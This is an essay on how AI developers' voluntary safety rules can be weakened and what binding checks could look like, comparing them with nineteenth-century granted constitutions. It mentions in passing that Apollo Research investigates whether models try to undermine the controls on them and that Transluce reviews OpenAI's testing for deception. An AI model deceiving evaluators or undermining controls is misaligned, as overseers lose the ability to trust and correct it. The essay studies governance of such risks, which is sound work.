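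Leading AI researchers are so scarce that they can sometimes influence a company without formal power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. One OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best people.

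Researchers at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Both explanations could be true, since the researchers were the first to see it.

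After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, researchers at the company complicated its attempts to reach a deal. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and publicly criticised the company's safety practices. Several remaining colleagues endorsed his concerns.

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They wanted governments to slow the industry down (Euronews, 2026, *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry*). They evidently did not expect their employers to slow down enough without government help.

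All of this influence depends on whether the company wants to keep the people who exercise it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" it needed to keep its systems safe.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

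Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company that trains dangerous models needs to control sensitive information. But an employee unsure what they may share will now probably tell an evaluator less. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or a manager, but not those who report it to a private evaluator.

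### A union at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's British staff want a formal say. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, dates their campaign to the removal of the weapons pledge in February 2025. One employee said that when they joined, the company "really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

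In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover around 1,000 people tied to the London office. The company declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. A union official said managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

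On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot if a union has enough support. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 1,200 staff are involved and that they expect to vote soon. A new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, so a third union, Prospect, may now also recruit in Google's British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

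If the staff voted in favour, Google would have to negotiate with the unions over pay, hours and holidays, the three subjects its spokesperson named. Negotiating over anything else would require Google's agreement. The organisers started the campaign because they want Google to leave its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to give staff a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Google could lawfully decline to discuss the contracts.

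Even if the developer agreed to a clause about military work, the clause might not bind it, because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless the agreement says in writing that it is. Staff might find it easier to secure a right to refuse certain projects than a ban on them, since such a right is closer to an ordinary term of employment. The right would also be easier to defend, because staff may lawfully strike over their working conditions but generally not over their employer's choice of customers.

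A right to refuse could make it harder for Google to act on some changes to its principles, though it would not stop Google from changing them. If enough of the people who understood a system refused to adapt it for weapons, Google would have to find others who could. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's British offices will copy them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged the same.

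METR's staff had by then been working at Anthropic for a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement in October and explained that evaluators could see information the company could not safely publish. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

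The power to redact has mattered in practice. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

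The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, and a reader who doubts METR's judgement cannot check it. Trusting METR is still better than relying on the company's word, because METR saw the evidence, took no payment and could say how much was missing.

Some people doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, pointing out that METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. This objection is harder to answer, because Amodei described the commitment as unilateral. Anthropic has in effect granted METR a right of inspection, as a king might grant a charter, whereas a bank has no power to dismiss its supervisors.

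Anthropic has also promised in the White House accord to have outside evaluators, but a company could keep that promise with a more agreeable evaluator. Anthropic already works with several others. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it less reason than METR has to publish alarming news. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report.

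OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with the four organisations listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

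Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

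Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often a developer's most capable. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

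NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme's restrictions with Altman's earlier pledge of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to invite these organisations in. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI settles on that position, the weaker commitment it signed will have replaced the stronger promise it made alone.

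In one respect, Transluce is in a better position than its limited access suggests. It cannot halt a release itself, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can. OpenAI confirmed that power in its agreement with California's attorney general. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

These evaluators can report that a company has weakened a safety rule or is ignoring it, which makes neglect much harder to hide, but they cannot prevent the company from changing its rules.

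### Asking the public

Most of the people an AI accident would harm are members of the public, not employees or inspectors. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online tool for finding statements that different groups of voters agree on.

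The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, dropped those that divided the participants, and turned the rest into a list of principles. About half of the list overlapped with the one Anthropic had written for Claude. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

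Anthropic chose the question, the participants and the rules for selecting statements, and it could ignore the answer. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the principles it used for Claude 3. Anthropic consulted the participants in the same sense that Napoleon consulted the notables he invited to Bayonne, but unlike Napoleon, it had told them that this was an experiment. They discussed only how a model should behave. No developer has put its safety framework to the public in this way, so nobody has asked a representative group how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept.

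### The empty levels

| Level | AI developers | Clothing brands in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Google's staff, when the company dropped its weapons pledge; researchers who campaign inside OpenAI and Anthropic; the thousand petitioners | Factory workers, under most audits before 2013 |
| Consulted | The public, in Anthropic's 2023 experiment; the unions at Google DeepMind so far; Goodfire at OpenAI | Labour groups that took part in planning the Alliance |
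| Signed | METR at Anthropic; METR, Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | None |
| Must consent to changes | None | Unions, under the Accord |
| Can enforce | None | Unions, through arbitration |

Putting the evaluators on the third level is generous, because they agreed the terms of their own access with the developers but had no part in writing the safety frameworks. A recognised union at Google DeepMind would reach the fourth level on pay and holidays, but on safety only if Google chose to allow it.

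AI staff, evaluators and the public do not reach either of the two highest levels. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the two attorneys general who dealt with OpenAI do, and none of them can block a change to a safety framework. A developer could give its staff or an evaluator that power by contract, with arbitration if it broke the contract, much as the clothing brands did.

The table also leaves out the power to resign, which has probably won AI researchers more than any formal right. That power may not last, because a company will lose less when a researcher resigns as models take over more of the research. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Staff who want a binding agreement therefore have good reason to ask for one soon.

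## Where a company differs from a nineteenth-century state

If a developer broke a contract with its staff, the staff could take the company to court. A king's subjects usually had no court that could enforce a constitution against him, because he appointed the judges and recognised no authority above his own. Companies also differ from monarchies in who can defend a rule, who can leave, how much rivals matter and how fast the rule goes out of date. Some of these differences make it easier for whoever made a rule to withdraw it, and others make it harder.

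### Law above the author

Every company owes its legal existence to a state, which can pass laws that bind it and whose courts it cannot dismiss. The German Confederation similarly banned kings from repealing a constitution unilaterally, but its federal assembly did not enforce the ban against the King of Hanover. The assembly consisted of envoys from the member governments, so rulers were judging another ruler. A judge in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, has less reason to side with a chief executive.

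Still, courts can apply only existing law, and little of it protects a developer's own safety rules. California's SB 53, for instance, lets a developer publish a weaker framework and follow that instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes a broader duty. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

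凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this status protects the board from angry investors when it puts safety before profit. Anthropic calls this "legal latitude". The same latitude would protect a board that dropped a safety rule, since it could argue that falling behind less careful rivals would be worse for humanity. Higher law therefore makes granted rules only a little less fragile in a company than in a kingdom, and it does so mainly because a legislature could one day make those rules mandatory.

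### Who can defend the rule

When Charles X issued his ordinances in July 1830, the newspaper editors and merchants they harmed knew it at once. A developer's safety rule mostly protects people who have never dealt with the company and will not notice that a change has put them at risk. Suppose that dropping a rule adds one chance in 10,000 each year of an accident that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but spread over eight billion people it adds about one in 80 million to each person's yearly risk of dying, which is far too little to make anyone protest.

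These people also have no standing in court. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from its purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance interests, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the price in Anthropic's November offering as $83 a share, so a campaign group could have gained the right to sue by buying about 24,000 shares. The group would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

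A king who withdrew a constitution had to worry about how his subjects would react, while a developer that withdraws its own rules does not have the same worry. This difference is probably the biggest reason such rules are fragile.

### Staff and customers can leave

Few subjects who disliked a constitution could afford to emigrate, and those who left did the king little harm. An AI researcher can join a competitor within weeks, which gives staff influence over the rules they care about. But the threat to leave can also defeat someone who is trying to restrain the company.

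OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

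That dispute did not concern a published safety rule, so it doesn't show whether the staff would have defended one. But many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, which would lose value if a long pause let a rival take the market. Customers are also more likely to leave a developer whose models have fallen behind than one that has loosened its safety policy. The freedom to leave therefore protects rules that are popular inside a company and lose it little business, but makes rules more fragile if following them would lose it a lot.

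### Rivals and competition law

A king who kept his constitution seldom lost ground to rivals by doing so, and after 1688 keeping to the settlement helped the English Crown borrow. A developer that holds back a model, however, can lose customers within weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and concludes that the company will not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so his conclusion was too strong, at least for short delays.

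A long delay would be harder to afford. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares, enough to fund a pause of some months but not of several years.

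An agreement with rivals would remove much of this pressure, but competition law limits such agreements. German rulers faced no such limit when they agreed on press restrictions at Carlsbad in 1819. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the Act does not allow the defence that competition is itself harmful.

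A pact among developers to hold back more powerful models might fail for the same reason. Agreeing on how to test models would be legally safer, because the companies would still compete to build better ones. Developers could also each adopt the same limit separately, as OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, though a court can sometimes infer an agreement from how competitors came to act alike.

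European law is somewhat more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, because the benefits to buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, since rivals can use an agreement about safety to agree to do less. Companies can follow limits imposed by a government without risking a breach of competition law, and they may lobby for those limits together.

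Competition makes a developer's own rules much more fragile than a king's, and competition law hinders the most obvious remedy.

### Rules that go out of date

A clause that lets parliament vote on taxes can remain useful for a century, but a safety rule may be obsolete within a year because it depends on what AI models can do and what people know about the danger. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protections. It had set that threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out a better one, and now thought the abilities it had in mind did not require third-level protections. Williams and Freund do not expect today's frameworks to remain adequate.

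Someone with a veto could have kept the old threshold in force, making the company spend time on protections it considered unnecessary. A demanding procedure need not prevent change. Amending Luxembourg's 1841 constitution required electing a chamber with twice the usual number of members, according to Gerkrath, and the country did this in 1848. But Luxembourg needed to amend its constitution once in seven years, whereas Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026.

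The need for frequent revision makes granted rules more fragile, because leadership can use each revision to remove inconvenient rules along with obsolete ones. It also weakens the case for a veto, since a counterparty that cannot tell obsolete rules from inconvenient ones will either block useful changes or approve bad ones.

### Why a board may be unable to bind its successors

A board would find it difficult to make its safety policy permanent, even if it wanted to. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company under the direction of its board, except where the law itself or the company's charter provides otherwise. Courts have inferred that directors must be free to use their own judgement, so a board cannot simply prevent future boards from making a decision. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that newly elected directors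 could not have removed for six months. The next board could also repeal a resolution never to weaken a safety policy, so such a resolution would probably offer little more protection than Louis XVIII's "for ever".

Boards sign long contracts, and Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power will bind its directors for years. Problems arise when a contract gives someone else a say in running the company. *Current Month (January 2026)* (Stark, 2026) describes the leading example, a 2014 agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and shareholders affiliated with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement gave him the right to approve most of the company's decisions (Mondaq).

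A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued, and in February 2024 it won. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster found that the agreement gave the founder authority that Delaware law reserves for the board (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). He held the provisions void under section 141(a).

Many companies had similar agreements, and the ruling left them unsure whether theirs were valid. Later that year, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18), and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) calls the ruling the catalyst. The section lets a company sign a contract with current or future shareholders agreeing not to take certain actions, or to take them only with somebody's consent. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the contract may contain only provisions that the company could lawfully have put in its charter.

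In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, but only because the pension fund had sued nine years after the agreement. The court held that the provisions were at most voidable, meaning they stand unless somebody challenges them in time. It did not rule on whether they breached section 141(a). Mondaq concludes that the question remains open under common law, though the new section gives companies more certainty.

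Section 122(18) matters for AI safety because a company can give a veto to someone who owns no shares, as long as it signs the contract with a shareholder. A developer could sign with a sympathetic investor and give the veto to a panel of safety experts. Directors would still owe the company their usual duties, and a court might have to resolve any conflict between those duties and the contract. But Delaware law is no longer much of an excuse for a developer to keep all its safety rules under its own control.

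### Charters, contracts and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

| Device | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | The board | The next board may disagree |
| Charter provision | The board and the shareholders together | The same people may control both |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The company may break it and pay damages |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, probably a large majority of shareholders | It chooses directors, who may still weaken a rule |

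A charter provision comes closest to a constitutional pact, because neither the directors nor the shareholders can amend it alone. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve a special share for its founders. They agreed, and that share now carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The founders can therefore give the shareholders' consent to an amendment themselves, unless it also needs a separate vote by holders of another class of share. Anthropic's charter has changed before. Willison (2026) found that in 2021 it gave the company's purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit.

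A company cannot amend a contract alone, but it may choose to break one. Courts usually award the other side money for its losses, so a safety organisation that had lost nothing itself might receive nothing. To stop the release of a model, it would need a contract that entitled it to a court order. The other side may also agree to excuse the company from its obligations. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement so that it could sell shares to the public at a good price.

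Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust protects the company's mission by choosing directors. It holds a class of share with no claim on profits but with the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of seven. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. Four were in office in October, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

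The trustees cannot order a director to keep a safety rule, because directors owe their duties to the company. They can replace a director who votes to weaken it, but 凤凰网 reports that their power over one of the Trust's four seats is limited. If they choose somebody for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. The holder of that seat and the three directors whom the founders can elect would together form a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

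The Trust can also weaken itself by leaving a seat empty. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and in October the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees had not replaced him. The Trust's directors then had three of six votes, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

It is less clear who could abolish the Trust. loops found nothing in that charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and converting its share into an ordinary one required its consent. But he presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. Fortune had also reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. If that power still exists and the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, nobody can use it without the founders' support.

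### Where the parallel holds

Despite these differences, the two kinds of granted rule came about in much the same way. Kings granted constitutions under pressure but presented them as gifts. Gerkrath describes this as a compromise in which they conceded the substance but not the form. Anthropic similarly took on expensive work that outsiders and recruits had wanted, but set it out in a policy that it calls voluntary and can amend.

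The texts are also ambiguous in similar ways. Gerkrath notes that royalists and liberals could each find their own meaning in a granted constitution, which presumably helped both to accept it. Anthropic's old policy could likewise reassure both people who wanted a promise to pause and people who wanted the company to keep building. The current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is.

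The meaning of an ambiguous rule depends largely on who has the power to insist on their reading, and that is not always the rule's author. The Statuto Albertino made Italy's government responsible only to the king on paper, but the government came to depend on parliament without any change to the wording.

The closest match is between the escape clauses. Charles X and Anthropic's leadership each had the right to decide whether their own clause applied. But Anthropic's clause was narrower than Article 14 of the 1814 Charter, which covered the security of the state, something almost anything might threaten. Even the wider version of Anthropic's clause depended on what a competitor was about to do, and outsiders could check that at least partly by looking at what competitors had released.

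A French king could change the Charter by ordinary statute, as Louis XVIII did in 1824 when he replaced partial elections to the Chamber of Deputies with general ones. But a statute needed the chambers' approval, and by July 1830 voters had returned a hostile majority. Charles X then used Article 14 instead and lost the throne. Anthropic never needed the equivalent clause in its policy because it could amend the policy first.

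This suggests that if a developer gave somebody a veto over amendments, it would have more reason to stretch its escape clause. The veto would then protect very little unless someone other than the developer decided when the clause applied. Outsiders could complain and staff could resign, but nobody could reinstate the safeguards the way the French chambers reinstated the Charter in 1830.

### What a pact would need

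In a company, a pact would need a counterparty who must consent before the leadership weakens a safety rule, though the leadership could remain free to strengthen it. An arbitrator would have to decide which changes count as weakening, because a developer that decided for itself could call any weakening a clarification. The arbitrator could also rule on the escape clause. The counterparty would need the unredacted test results, to judge whether a rule is obsolete or just inconvenient, and the right to ask a court to stop a release. The company must not be able to replace a counterparty it finds troublesome.

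At Anthropic, the Trust would be the easiest choice for the other party to a pact. Anthropic could require the trustees' approval for changes to its safety policy, instead of only consulting them, and put that requirement in its charter so that the board could not remove it alone. But the trustees choose one another, so they would represent the public even less directly than the German estates represented their countries.

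Employees know more about the models than the trustees do. Anthropic has already created a class of shares that gives employees a vote on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The company could also let employees vote on any weakening of its safety policy. However, those who also own ordinary shares would be voting on a rule that might cost them money.

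An outside evaluator such as METR would be better placed to judge whether a rule was obsolete. It would need some financial independence from the company, and Anthropic already bars organisations that review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. A share with no claim on profits, like the Trust's, might let an evaluator sign a contract under section 122(18) without giving it a stake in the share price.

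Only a government answers to most of the people an accident would harm, and it can also bind a developer's rivals. But in February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A developer may therefore need more than one counterparty, with a government protecting the rules meant to prevent catastrophic accidents, and trustees or staff protecting the limits on what governments may do with its models.
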